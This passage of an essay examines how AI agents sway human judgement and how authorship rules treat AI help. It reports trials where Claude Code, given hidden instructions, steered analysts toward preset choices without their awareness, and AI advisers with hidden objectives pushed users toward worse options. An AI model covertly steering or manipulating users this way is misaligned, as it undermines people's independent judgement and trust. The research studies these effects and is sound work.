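If Wheeler and colleagues had used only matching pictures, the technique would have seemed to work. The helpers' sincerity didn't show that it worked either, because they couldn't feel themselves guiding the hand. They credited another person with their own words. An LLM user risks the opposite mistake of taking credit for a judgement the program supplied.

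The same method works on professional judgement. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with altered asking prices. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the asking price influenced them as much as it influenced undergraduates. The students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their own judgement.

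A wrong answer is easy to recognise when the task is to name a picture of a key. If two options are both defensible, neither is wrong, so researchers have to vary which option the helper favours.

### Four choices and a recommendation

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial that did this with 50 professional analysts and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The analysts practised causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates what effect one thing has on another. They worked with Claude Code for about an hour on data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for farms that chose to join. They had to estimate how much the service helped and then recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 percent, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家*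 (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

The analysts had to make four analytical choices before the recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare their levels of output, adjusting for other differences | Compare how much each group changed over time |
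| Which farms to cover | All the cooperative's members | Only farms that enrolled |
| How to average the results | Count every farm equally | Give more weight to farms that produce more |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | End it |

Such choices can decide the result. Suppose the cooperative has one huge farm that grows 90 percent of its crops, and nine small farms that grow the rest. The service raises output by 1 percent on the huge farm and 10 percent on each small one. If every farm counts equally, the average gain is 9.1 percent, well above the board's threshold. If farms count in proportion to what they produce, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.9 percent, well below it. Both methods are valid, but the first measures the gain for a typical member and the second measures the gain in the total harvest.

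For each analyst and each of the five decisions, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour. The researchers put these leanings in hidden instructions without telling the analysts. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the instructions also required the agent to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

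### How often the coin flip decided

On the four analytical choices, the analysts took the agent's favoured option 86 percent of the time. Some of this agreement was luck, because an analyst who ignored the agent would still pick that option half the time.

Let d be the share of choices that depended on the agent's leaning. In the remaining share, 1 − d, the analysts would have matched it half the time by chance. So:

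d + (1 − d)/2 = 0.86

Multiplying by 2 gives d + 1 = 1.72, so d = 0.72. The coin flip determined about 72 percent of the choices, and the analysts made the other 28 percent or so independently of it. Herdagdelen and colleagues compared the groups directly and got the same figure. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if their agent favoured it than if their agent favoured the alternative.

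If every one of those choices was deferral, which means adopting a tool's option because the tool favours it, the share of deferral was 72 percent. This figure also assumes that nobody chose an option out of resistance to the agent. If people did so in 5 percent of choices, the agent must have drawn them towards its side in 77 percent to produce the same agreement.

The agent probably often supplied an opinion where the analyst had none, since in 77 percent of decisions it stated its view before the analyst had taken a position. It also changed existing opinions. When an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60 percent of the time. The registered estimate was that disagreement raised the chance of switching by 53 points, which implies that about 7 percent switched when the agent agreed with them.

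The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 points more likely to make a recommendation that matched the agent's leaning, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The trial also did not establish that the agent could lead analysts to recommend a policy that their own estimate contradicted. The estimated effect was 23 points, but with so few people it could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.11).

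This is some evidence that the analysts weren't simply obeying. When they made a recommendation, they had a number to compare with the board's threshold, and a number is harder to dismiss than a preference between two methods. But the agent had already influenced that number. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues predicted each recommendation from the four analytical leanings alone and were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. As with the farms above, an analyst can draw the final conclusion herself from an estimate that depended on somebody else's choices.

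### What the analysts said afterwards

The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. No one suspected that the agent's views had been set in advance. KIberblick reports that people who followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

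The 15 percent figure is less damning than it sounds, because an analyst asked why she measured yield per hectare will naturally talk about yields, just as someone who learned a method from a textbook explains the method without citing the book. Leaving out the agent doesn't prove that she was unaware of it, but a manager who reads her justification will usually find no sign that the agent argued for her choice, or that she would probably have defended the opposite choice if the coin had landed the other way.

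The analysts who felt that the recommendation was theirs may also have been partly right, because they were rating the last of five decisions, where the agent's direct influence was weakest. But they may not have accounted for the agent's influence on the four earlier decisions.

### Limits of the trial

Herdagdelen and colleagues instructed the agent to take sides, and an ordinary agent might argue less persistently. But ordinary agents aren't neutral either, since the agent chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs when it had no assigned leaning. In everyday use, its preferences would tend to push every analyst the same way. If ten teams used it to evaluate the service separately and all reached the same answer, a board might mistake the agent's preferences for ten independent judgements.

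The trial used a single task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. A specialist who has spent 20 years with the same cooperative would have firmer views about which farms matter. Anthropic also makes the agent, though it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how easily the agent sways people.

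The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from looking at the data and then choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result. The main effect here is so large that the choice among reasonable analyses is unlikely to have created it. Late registration matters more for the smaller effects, but the researchers reported that two of these were not significant, which is some reassurance that they didn't choose their analyses this way.

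### Persuasion or deferral

Taking somebody's advice because they gave good reasons for it is ordinary thinking. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, defines persuasion as changing people's minds with reasons they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation, which deceives them. By that definition the agent used persuasion, because it made the best honest case for an option that a competent analyst could choose. Many of the analysts could repeat the argument afterwards, and a person who finds an argument convincing and can restate it has a fair claim to the conclusion.

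On this reading, the analysts may even pass the control test, under which a thought is yours if different reasons would have changed it. The agent gave other analysts different reasons, and those analysts made different choices.

Choosing between two options requires comparing them. An analyst who hears why yield per hectare is a good measure learns that it is acceptable, but not that it is better than yield per unit of cost, which also has a good case. However carefully she weighs the reasons for one measure, she can't choose between the two without considering the case for the other. KIberblick reports that the agent rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other option. In 39 percent of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Some may have compared the options silently, since they were trained to know both, but we would expect this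 pattern more from deferral than from persuasion.

The repeated arguments don't settle whether an analyst was convinced or just went along with the agent. An analyst who went along and later had to explain herself would give the same argument as one who was convinced, because it was the one she had.

People don't respond only to good reasons. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated their options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI adviser. For each decision, the researchers designed one option to be best and three to be worse. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote a worse option. They raised the odds that people would prefer it by roughly five to eight times, yet between 76 and 87 percent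 of their users called them helpful. Since a better option was available each time, good reasons alone can't explain the shift. But these advisers worked against their users, so they may have misled people who were honestly trying to weigh what they heard. In the analysts' trial, by contrast, Claude Code's instructions required it to be honest.

Changes to the analysts' trial could separate the two explanations:

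| Change | If reasons persuaded the analysts | If the analysts deferred |
|---|---|---|
| The agent states a preference and gives no reasons | Agreement falls towards 50 percent | Agreement stays near 86 percent |
| The agent gives the best case for both options, then states a preference | Agreement falls, since both cases are good | Agreement stays high |
| The agent supports its preference with a plainly bad argument | Agreement falls | Agreement stays high |
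| The analysts do a similar task alone a week later, with some facts changed | They use the argument where it fits and drop it where it doesn't | They repeat the old choice regardless, or have no settled view |

The last change would best show whether a judgement has become someone's own. Suppose an analyst accepted yield per unit of cost because the agent pointed out that farms can buy higher yields with more fertiliser. If the next cooperative's cost records are unreliable, an analyst who understood the reason would see that the measure no longer works well, while one who had only accepted the agent's choice might use it again.

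Deferral can also be sensible. According to IT之家, 55 percent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with the agent. These results give analysts excellent reason to trust the agent's code, and they support the claim that such tools extend an analyst's abilities. But a good record at avoiding errors is no reason to defer to the agent on whether a cooperative should care more about its typical member or its total harvest, which depends on what the cooperative is for. An analyst working quickly through a long session may start trusting the agent on such choices because its code has been reliable.

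The results probably reflect a mix of persuasion and deferral, in unknown proportions. Either way, the analysts would have reached different judgements if they had been randomly assigned differently, and very few of their written justifications would have given a reader reason to suspect this.

### Why expertise protects people less than they expect

IT之家 reports that experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably change how far the analysts followed the agent. This seems to conflict with *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), a study from the same month in which 20 professionals thought aloud while using an AI agent on a data-science test from a real hiring process. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts finished less of the test, but they more often broke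 the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output.

The difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. Iqbal's participants could produce invalid solutions, which experts are good at noticing. In the analysts' trial both options were valid, so there was no error to notice. Requarth makes a similar distinction between recognising that a suggestion is wrong and recognising that one's whole view of a problem has shifted. A neuroscientist can reject every bad comment an LLM makes on her grant proposal and still spend the afternoon on the weakness it mentioned. Her expertise helps her identify bad comments, but not work out which weakness she would otherwise have worked on.

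Knowing how LLMs work may not help either. Requarth cites a study in which people used ChatGPT on law school admission test questions. Those who knew more about AI were more confident in their estimates of how well they had done, but their estimates were less accurate.

### Remembering whose idea it was

The analysts answered questions straight after the task. People often have to say what an LLM contributed much later, when a publisher or employer asks. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested whether people can do this after a delay. Their 184 participants came up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each idea. They had a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, so they had it for both steps, only one, or neither. A week later the researchers showed them their 40 sentences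 mixed with 20 they had never seen, and asked where each idea and each sentence had come from.

Memory was worst when people had used the chatbot for one step and worked alone on the other. Compared with work done entirely alone, the odds of correctly naming an idea's source were 95 percent lower when the idea came from a session with the chatbot and the person wrote the sentence alone, and 86 percent lower when the person had the idea alone and used the chatbot for the sentence.

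A drop in odds can sound larger than the drop in accuracy it represents. Suppose people were right 95 percent of the time about work done alone, which is odds of 19 to 1. Odds 95 percent lower would be 0.95 to 1, so they would be right about 49 percent of the time. Odds 86 percent lower would be 2.66 to 1, or about 73 percent. The starting figure is invented, but with any plausible one, people are right much less often about the mixed cases.

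The two mistakes are also opposites. Participants had to name either themselves or the AI as the source, so they could wrongly claim an idea from a chatbot session as their own or wrongly credit the AI with an idea they had alone. Many people who use an LLM say that the ideas were theirs and the AI only helped with the wording. Zindulka and colleagues found that people who had actually worked that way were more likely than unaided writers to credit the AI with their own ideas. People who put an AI's idea into their own words were the ones likely to claim an idea that wasn't theirs.

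This may overstate how often people are wrong, since having a chatbot available doesn't mean it supplied the idea. A participant might have typed three ideas of her own into the chat and asked for two more. All five would count as made with AI, though she might reasonably remember three as hers.

People overestimated the accuracy of their memories by 12 percent for ideas and 6 percent for sentences. A writer who sincerely says a month later that "the argument was mine" may therefore be wrong, and a record of the prompts is better evidence than her confidence.

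### When work feels like one's own

If people can't reliably remember a contribution, they might still have felt at the time whether the work was theirs. The evidence is mixed but suggests this feeling depends on who led the work.

In *Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), 302 people wrote an argumentative essay of at least 300 words in up to 30 minutes, with an LLM beside the text editor. Before each new prompt, they rated how confident they were that they could finish alone and how much they trusted the LLM. Over the session, their confidence generally fell and their trust in the LLM rose. People whose confidence fell were more likely to ask the LLM to edit the essay directly. Those whose confidence fell and then recovered asked more often for review and feedback. People whose confidence held steady felt more like the author. They also contributed more of the final text,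 as measured by how they used the LLM's output.

In this study, felt authorship went together with a measurable contribution, so it isn't an illusion in general. The study doesn't show whether asking for edits lowers confidence or low confidence leads people to ask for edits, because Park and colleagues let everyone use the LLM as they liked. Also, 19 percent of participants said the constant ratings had distracted them or made them more careful.

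Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe one recent task with AI that felt like their own and one that didn't. People felt the work was their own when they had led, revised or rewritten it, but not when they had only approved it. "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge", one wrote. Some said that rejecting a bad draft had helped them discover what they wanted.

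People often felt strong ownership of work they weren't sure they could have done alone. Only 42 percent were sure they could have done their high-ownership task without AI, compared with 63 percent for the task they disowned. One respondent had stopped writing children's books because they couldn't draw the pictures they imagined, and felt strong ownership once AI illustrated them. The disowned tasks were often routine emails that the person could easily have written but didn't care about. These results are the best support in these studies for the view that such tools extend people's own abilities. However, the sample was small and unrepresentative, because Wei and colleagues recruited mainly through professional networks and social media, got 52 complete responses, and attracted many heavy users of AI.

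A user's sense of having led the work is weaker evidence when the AI supplied the options. Wang and Pushkarna (2026), in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, tested a system that asks users about their intentions before it makes a picture, story or video, and offers three to five answers to each question. All eight participants said the questions gave them more agency than their usual tools, and half felt strong ownership of what they made. But one felt none, because every step had offered options, and by the end this person no longer knew whether the result was what they had originally wanted.

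That tester noticed the problem because the system presented the options as choices. The analysts working with Claude Code usually received an argument for just one option, in the middle of a conversation. They asked the questions, gave the instructions and approved the results, so by the standard of Wei's respondents they had good reason to feel in charge.

### How often conversations show severe loss of judgement

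Data from ordinary use seem far more reassuring than the 72 percent. *Who's in Charge?*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, used an automated program to check about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that they might distort a person's beliefs about reality, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. It found severe potential for distorted beliefs in roughly one conversation in 1,300, distorted value judgements in about one in 2,100, and distorted actions in about one in 6,000. Milder signs appeared in roughly one conversation in 50 to 70.

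At those rates, a million conversations would include about 480 with severe potential to distort someone's value judgements. That is a tiny share of conversations, but it amounts to a lot of people because more than a billion use AI. Most people asking an LLM to fix a spreadsheet or plan a meal are plainly not handing over their judgement in this sense.

The figures and the analysts' trial measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. The classifier looked for cases such as a user who asks an LLM whether her partner is manipulative, accepts its verdict and sends the message it drafts for her. In the analysts' sessions, a professional discussed statistical methods with an agent that gave honest reasons for a defensible choice. Nothing in such a conversation looks like a loss of independent judgement. The researchers could detect the agent's influence only because they gave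 other analysts an agent that argued the other way, and a transcript from ordinary use has no such comparison.

The trial measured choices between two defensible methods, made with an agent that had instructions to prefer one, so it doesn't imply that people surrender 72 percent of their judgements to LLMs in general. Many everyday requests involve no such choice, and in others the user cares too much about the answer to be swayed by the LLM. The rate for a columnist who asks an LLM which of his arguments is strongest could be close to the analysts' rate or far below it. To find out, someone would have to randomly assign which argument the LLM recommends and see which one he publishes.

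## Credit, blame and the rules of authorship

Suppose the experiment found that the columnist publishes whichever argument the LLM recommends. Readers would rightly blame him if the argument contained a false figure, but they would have much less reason to praise him if it was brilliant. *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) argues that the same is true of LLM users in general.

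### Why blame can exceed credit

Their argument has three premises:

1. People can be to blame for a bad result that they caused through recklessness or negligence, even if they didn't intend it and put little work into it.
2. People deserve credit for a good result only if they brought it about through effort, talent or sacrifice.
3. A person can produce text with an LLM without much of any of these.
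4. So a person can be fully to blame for bad text from an LLM and yet deserve little credit for good text.

Premise 1 is familiar from ordinary life. If a pharmacist prints an LLM's leaflet without reading it, and it gives ten times the safe dose, having spent only 30 seconds on it is no excuse. But the premise covers only carelessness. If she had checked the dose against a standard reference book that contained a misprint, she would still have to correct the leaflet and warn her customers, though she would hardly be to blame. People can therefore be answerable for more than they are to blame for. The blame may also shrink as LLMs improve, because trusting a reliable tool is less careless, as when a shopkeeper relies on his calculator.

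One could object that Premise 2 compares different things. The careless pharmacist is to blame for not checking the leaflet, so we should compare her with one who checks it carefully. That pharmacist deserves some credit, even though neither of them wrote the text. This comparison removes much of the asymmetry. Some of it remains, because people expect pharmacists to check doses and seldom praise anyone for doing what they had to do.

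The premise also makes credit too easy to earn. Someone who regenerates an essay 200 times until he likes the result has made an effort, but unless he can tell good essays from bad ones, the essay's quality doesn't come from his ability. Sosa's account of the archer handles this case better because it ties credit to success that comes from skill.

Premise 3 is true of only some users. It is false, for example, of the blogger who reads the sources and challenges every sentence. The conclusion therefore holds more strongly for some users than for others. Porsdam Mann and colleagues accept this when they say that credit is limited if people exerted little effort.

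They also expect the asymmetry to create "achievement gaps", in which work has good results that nobody can take credit for. For example, a translation agency might have a translator check an LLM's translations of medicine leaflets. The client praises the software when 200 leaflets are right, but calls her when one is wrong. She deserves credit for the mistakes she caught, but they don't appear in the finished leaflets.

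### How people divide the credit

In 2024 Earp, Porsdam Mann, Liu and colleagues published an experiment in which they asked people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore how much credit or blame someone deserved for a beneficial or harmful text. The writer had worked alone, with a standard LLM, or with an LLM personalised to them. Participants generally gave more credit to users of the personalised LLM than to users of the standard one. The type of LLM made no significant difference to blame, with a partial exception among Chinese participants. British participants blamed the writer more for a harmful text if the writer had used either type of LLM.

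This pattern fits the asymmetry, since credit depended on the user's connection with the tool while blame mostly did not. But the extra credit is hard to justify under the control test. A model trained on a columnist's past work may imitate her well and still produce an argument she has never considered. If she publishes it unread, her earlier columns explain the style and perhaps some of the quality, but she didn't think the argument through.

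For *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (2025), Jessica He, Stephanie Houde and Justin Weisz surveyed 155 knowledge workers. The credit these workers gave a partner depended on the type and amount of its contribution and on who took the initiative. They consistently gave an AI less credit than a human for an equivalent contribution.

The user doesn't necessarily deserve the credit that the AI doesn't get. The Shapley shares of a chess result have to add up to the whole result, but the praise people deserve for a piece of work doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. If an LLM supplies a paragraph's only good idea and a program can't deserve praise, perhaps nobody deserves praise for that idea.

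### Authorship as answerability

Bjerre defines the author as the person who can answer for a text, so he does not have to divide the credit. He takes from the critic Roland Barthes the claim that no writer is the sole origin of a text, and from the philosopher Michel Foucault the claim that an author's name is a way of attributing texts, which has changed over time and which another culture might do without. He concludes that in our culture the name identifies someone whom others can call on to answer for the text.

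Barthes and Foucault don't quite lead to that conclusion. Barthes wanted to free readers from the author's authority over what a text means, so he gave the person who signed it no special standing to explain it. Foucault thought an author's name had several functions, including grouping texts and identifying whom the authorities could punish. Bjerre proposes that answering for the text matters most, which is sensible for a newspaper column or a medical leaflet but less convincing for a poem. Duman, van Heerden and Bas (2026), in *The question of AI authorship*, recall the critics Wimsatt and Beardsley, who argued in 1946 that a poet's intention is not a standard for judging whether a poem succeeds.

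Bjerre supports his view with a 2026 study of 70 clinicians. They averaged 75 percent on diagnostic cases with conventional resources, 82 percent when an AI gave a second opinion after their own judgement, and 85 percent when the AI went first and they evaluated its assessment. The study was meant to generate hypotheses, so the gap between 82 and 85 may mean little. But the study does suggest that doctors can take responsibility for a good diagnosis without first reasoning their way to it. However, a doctor who approved every AI diagnosis without reading it would be just as responsible to her patients.

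Suppose the chair of a charity signs a 12-page submission to a parliamentary inquiry into flood insurance. Her assistant had an LLM write it from a one-sentence request. She reads it once, agrees with it and is willing to defend it in public. If being an author only means being answerable for the text, she is its author, although she had no part in the reasoning.

Bjerre can reply that he also wants people to keep the capacity to understand, evaluate and redirect the work. But the chair had that capacity and didn't use it. She knows a lot about flood insurance and could have told the LLM to start again. To exclude her, Bjerre would have to require that she evaluated the argument and would have redirected it if she had found it inadequate, which is the control test.

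She might later make the argument her own by testing it as she prepares for the inquiry's questions, but she hadn't done so when she signed.

### What a signature tells the reader

Readers treat a signature as evidence that the signer believes the text and has taken some care over it, and they often have no time to check for themselves.

Careless writers make a careful writer's signature less informative when readers can't tell them apart. Suppose 20 of every 100 claims an LLM drafts are false. A careful writer deletes 15 of the false claims and publishes the other 85 claims, of which about 6 percent are false. A careless writer publishes all 100, of which 20 percent are false. If half of all writers are careless, 25 of every 185 published claims are false, or about 14 percent.

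TsviBT's *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), posted on the reasoning and AI forum LessWrong, starts from the claim that readers care about the thinking behind words as well as the words. If two people published identical texts after thinking very differently, readers would have reason to treat the texts differently. Someone who makes an assertion stakes some reputation on it, implies good reason to believe it, and can answer follow-up questions. TsviBT holds that LLM text has no such thinker behind it, so it isn't testimony and people shouldn't share it as if somebody had written it.

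In one of TsviBT's examples, David decides to shun Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, but both are relying on Eve. If David could trace the claims back, he would find one witness instead of two. Readers can likewise mistake one source for two when two columnists take a claim from the same LLM and each publish it under their own name.

Several readers objected that LLMs do investigate problems and correct themselves. TsviBT replied that even if LLMs had minds, their text would not be the user's testimony. This version of the argument is better because it doesn't depend on what LLMs are. Another reader pointed out that nearly the same complaint applies to human ghostwriters, who caused less trouble only because they cost far more.

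A third reply limits the argument's scope. If a post contained a 2,000-digit counterexample to the Collatz conjecture that a computer could easily verify, the counterexample would be just as valuable coming from an LLM. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. But a post of interviews with Vietnam veterans about abuses they saw would be worthless if an LLM had made the interviews up. A newspaper column usually contains both kinds of claim. Readers can check its arithmetic, but they have to take the writer's word for "I have never seen a bond market like this".

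TsviBT also concedes that thinking about a text can improve it even if the words stay the same, provided the person would have changed them on finding a fault. A writer who has applied this same control test to an LLM's paragraph can reasonably offer it as her own testimony. TsviBT says that anyone who has investigated a surprising claim could write something better themselves, but this is doubtful for people who write badly or in a second language.

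The maintainers of the programming language Rust describe a more direct harm to readers in the Rust Blog's *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026). Volunteers review the code contributors submit, and some contributors paste the reviewers' comments into an LLM and paste its answers back. "If we wanted an LLM's opinion, we could have asked it ourselves", the maintainers write. They call the practice a breach of trust, because reviewers assume they are talking to a real person who wants to do their best work.

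### Forum rules

LessWrong used to bar first-time writers from including any AI text. Its guideline for established users was to spend at least a minute on every 50 words and to include nothing they hadn't verified or didn't understand. In March 2026 LessWrong announced a new policy that explicitly draws on TsviBT's essay. Writers must put "LLM output" in a labelled block. The term covers text that an LLM wrote, even if a person then edited it, and text that a person wrote and an LLM substantially revised. Light editing by an LLM is exempt, as are facts, arguments and examples that an LLM helped to find or develop, as long as a person writes the sentences.

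The moderators' rule therefore requires a label from a woman who works out her own argument and has an LLM rewrite it, but not from a man who gets his whole argument from an LLM and writes it up himself. This is odd for a rule about testimony. The moderators argue that a writer may not believe a sentence someone else composed, and may discover this only when a reader asks why he is so confident. But the man could be just as unable to answer when a reader asks about his argument.

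Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, objected that he dictates a rough draft, has an LLM turn it into prose in his style, and then edits the result. He suggested that writers could instead declare that they stand by the content as much as if they had written it themselves. A moderator answered that he applied roughly this standard but didn't trust people to judge it, because even respected users often got it wrong. The moderators told Nanda that his posts were fine, and none of the four he had linked would have set off their detector. In practice, the moderators want writers to be answerable for their content and use the wording as a rough sign of whether they are.

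The EA Forum (2026), which serves people interested in effective altruism, first asked writers to disclose their AI use. Some disclosed things that didn't matter, and many others disclosed too little. Since July it has scanned every post and labelled it with the level of AI writing. Gwern, in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* (2024), proposed a rule based on quality instead, under which people may post AI text if a human has improved it. That would keep out a lot of worthless text, but someone can improve an essay's style without having any view about its argument.

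### Copyright

Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself, so the US Copyright Office's January 2025 report on AI and copyright focuses on whether a person controlled the expression. It concludes that, with the technology then available, prompts alone don't give the user enough control. In one of its examples, someone asks for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The system determined the cat's breed and pose and added an unrequested human hand holding the newspaper.

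In the Copyright Office's view, revising a prompt many times doesn't make the user the author of the output, because the user is still accepting or rejecting what the system offers. In 2023 the Office refused to register an image by Jason Allen, who said he had used at least 624 prompts, unless he gave up his claim to the AI-generated parts. People who use AI can still hold copyright in their own text or drawings where these remain visible in the output, in their own changes to the output, and in a creative arrangement of AI material.

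The courts have considered the more extreme claim that a machine can be the author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register copyright in a picture, listing his AI system as its only author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him, holding that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The court noted, among other reasons, that the Act ties the length of copyright to the author's life and provides for heirs. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in March 2026. The ruling did not determine how much control a person needs to count as the author. Porsdam Mann and colleagues call a work below that threshold "authorless".

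The Office applies something like the control test, but to the words and images rather than the thinking. If a woman gives an LLM a complete and original argument against a tax, she might have no copyright in the sentences it writes for her, while someone who puts her argument in his own words has copyright in his sentences.

### Journals

According to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), most academic publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which says that AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for the work.

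Human authors have to do more than take responsibility. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires every author to contribute substantially to the research, help draft or revise the paper, approve the final version and be accountable for it. Porsdam Mann and colleagues think an LLM can arguably meet the first two requirements but not the last two.

Suppose a researcher gives an LLM a set of patient records and asks it to find something publishable. The LLM designs the analysis, interprets the results and writes the paper, and he approves it unchanged. Despite its contribution, the LLM can't be an author because it can't be accountable for the paper. The researcher can be accountable, but he may not have contributed enough to qualify. If the journal applies its criteria strictly, the paper may therefore have no author.

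Journals also make an exception for language editing. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, has let authors leave out of their disclosures any AI help with the grammar, style and readability of text they wrote themselves. The exemption excludes "generative editorial work", and authors must agree that the edits reflect their original work. The rule is sensible for a chemist writing in her second language, but it assumes that editing the style doesn't change the claims, and the essays about self-driving cars showed that an author has to check this. Porsdam Mann and colleagues would exempt only the rephrasing of a small amount of text. For other uses, they would have authors submit their prompts and the LLM's output as an appendix. They did this themselves because they had used ChatGPT to brainstorm.

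### Who signs a proof

The question is most pressing in mathematics, because AI now produces complete proofs. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) holds that credit and responsibility belong to humans, not to automated systems. It adds that AI may obscure the "collective human labor" behind a result but doesn't replace it. The International Mathematical Union endorses the declaration, which had 4,445 signatories by late November.

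OpenAI disagrees. In May its model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart, and the paper listed only "OpenAI" as its author. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the writers of Computational Complexity that the whole company had achieved the result, so they shouldn't single out the people who prompted the model and checked its proof. In August OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* went further, saying that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the proof came about. Staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness.

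Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic lists Claude as an author. When the company announced its own disproof of Erdős's conjecture, a reader commented on Computational Complexity that "now we have 'Claude' as an author :)". But Anthropic's staff don't always present results this way. Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) recounts that the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on his own website as something he had done "working with Claude".

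The mathematician Michael Harris, who helped write the Leiden Declaration, answered OpenAI in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*. He calls the Declaration's rule a political statement, not a consequence of the concept of an author. He also quotes a co-author of the Declaration, who thought it clever of OpenAI to "take all responsibility and no credit". Harris ran OpenAI's statement through the AI detector Pangram, which flagged the sentence about misrepresentation as AI-written, though he has no opinion on Pangram's reliability.

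OpenAI's position is at least coherent if Porsdam Mann and colleagues are right that a person or company can be responsible for a result without deserving credit for it. One of Harris's readers disagrees, and thinks whoever will take the blame for a paper's bad points should get the credit for its good ones. Another reader would let people list an AI as a co-author, since the human authors take responsibility for everything in the paper anyway.

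When a company signs a proof, readers know who will correct a mistake, but not who or what found the proof. Naming Claude supplies that information, but Claude can't lose a job or a reputation if the proof is wrong. Under the Declaration's rule, a person remains responsible, but credit may go to someone who did little of the mathematics. Dahlgren, in *The Leiden Declaration*, gives the example of Erdős problem 1196, which GPT-5.4 Pro solved using a prompt written by Liam Price. Various experts verified the solution. Whoever signs the proof will have to answer for it, even though the model found it and the experts may understand it best.

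Harris points out that the Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes leading computer science journals, requires every author to be an identifiable human who made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility. To publish there, OpenAI would have to name people as authors. If OpenAI's account is right and the system generated all the mathematical arguments, those people would have to base their claim to authorship on preparing the manuscripts and the computer-checked versions.

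Other mathematicians would rather change what earns credit. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would credit only what standard AI tools cannot reproduce, such as choosing the problem or making the decisive observation. Anything the tools can reproduce would earn no credit, even if a person did it by hand. This may be a fair way to decide which papers a journal needs, but it is a poor guide to who did the thinking, because a student who spent a month proving a lemma would lose her credit once a new model could prove it too.

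In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose that universities rely less on papers and more on talks, discussion and oral examination when they hire. A committee could ask a candidate what happens to her theorem if she drops one assumption. The committee would learn a lot from her answer about whether she understands the theorem, though it still wouldn't know who first proved it.

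### Which test each rule follows

| Rule or practice | What decides | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| US copyright | Whether a person controlled the expression | Control, but only over words and images |
| Medical journals | Whether someone contributed and is accountable | Answerability, plus a real contribution |
| LessWrong and the EA Forum | Who or what wrote the sentences | Origin, but only of the wording |
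| Rust Blog | Whether contributors answer reviewers themselves | Answerability |
| *Leiden Declaration* | Whether a human takes responsibility | Answerability |
| Claude as a listed author | What produced the proof | Origin |
| OpenAI's signature | Which company's system and staff produced the proof, and who vouches for it | Origin and answerability |
| Etingof and Gerovitch | Whether someone can discuss the mathematics | Understanding |

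No rule in the table applies the control test to the reasoning itself, probably because editors can scan the wording or ask for a signature far more easily than they can find out whose reasons shaped the argument.
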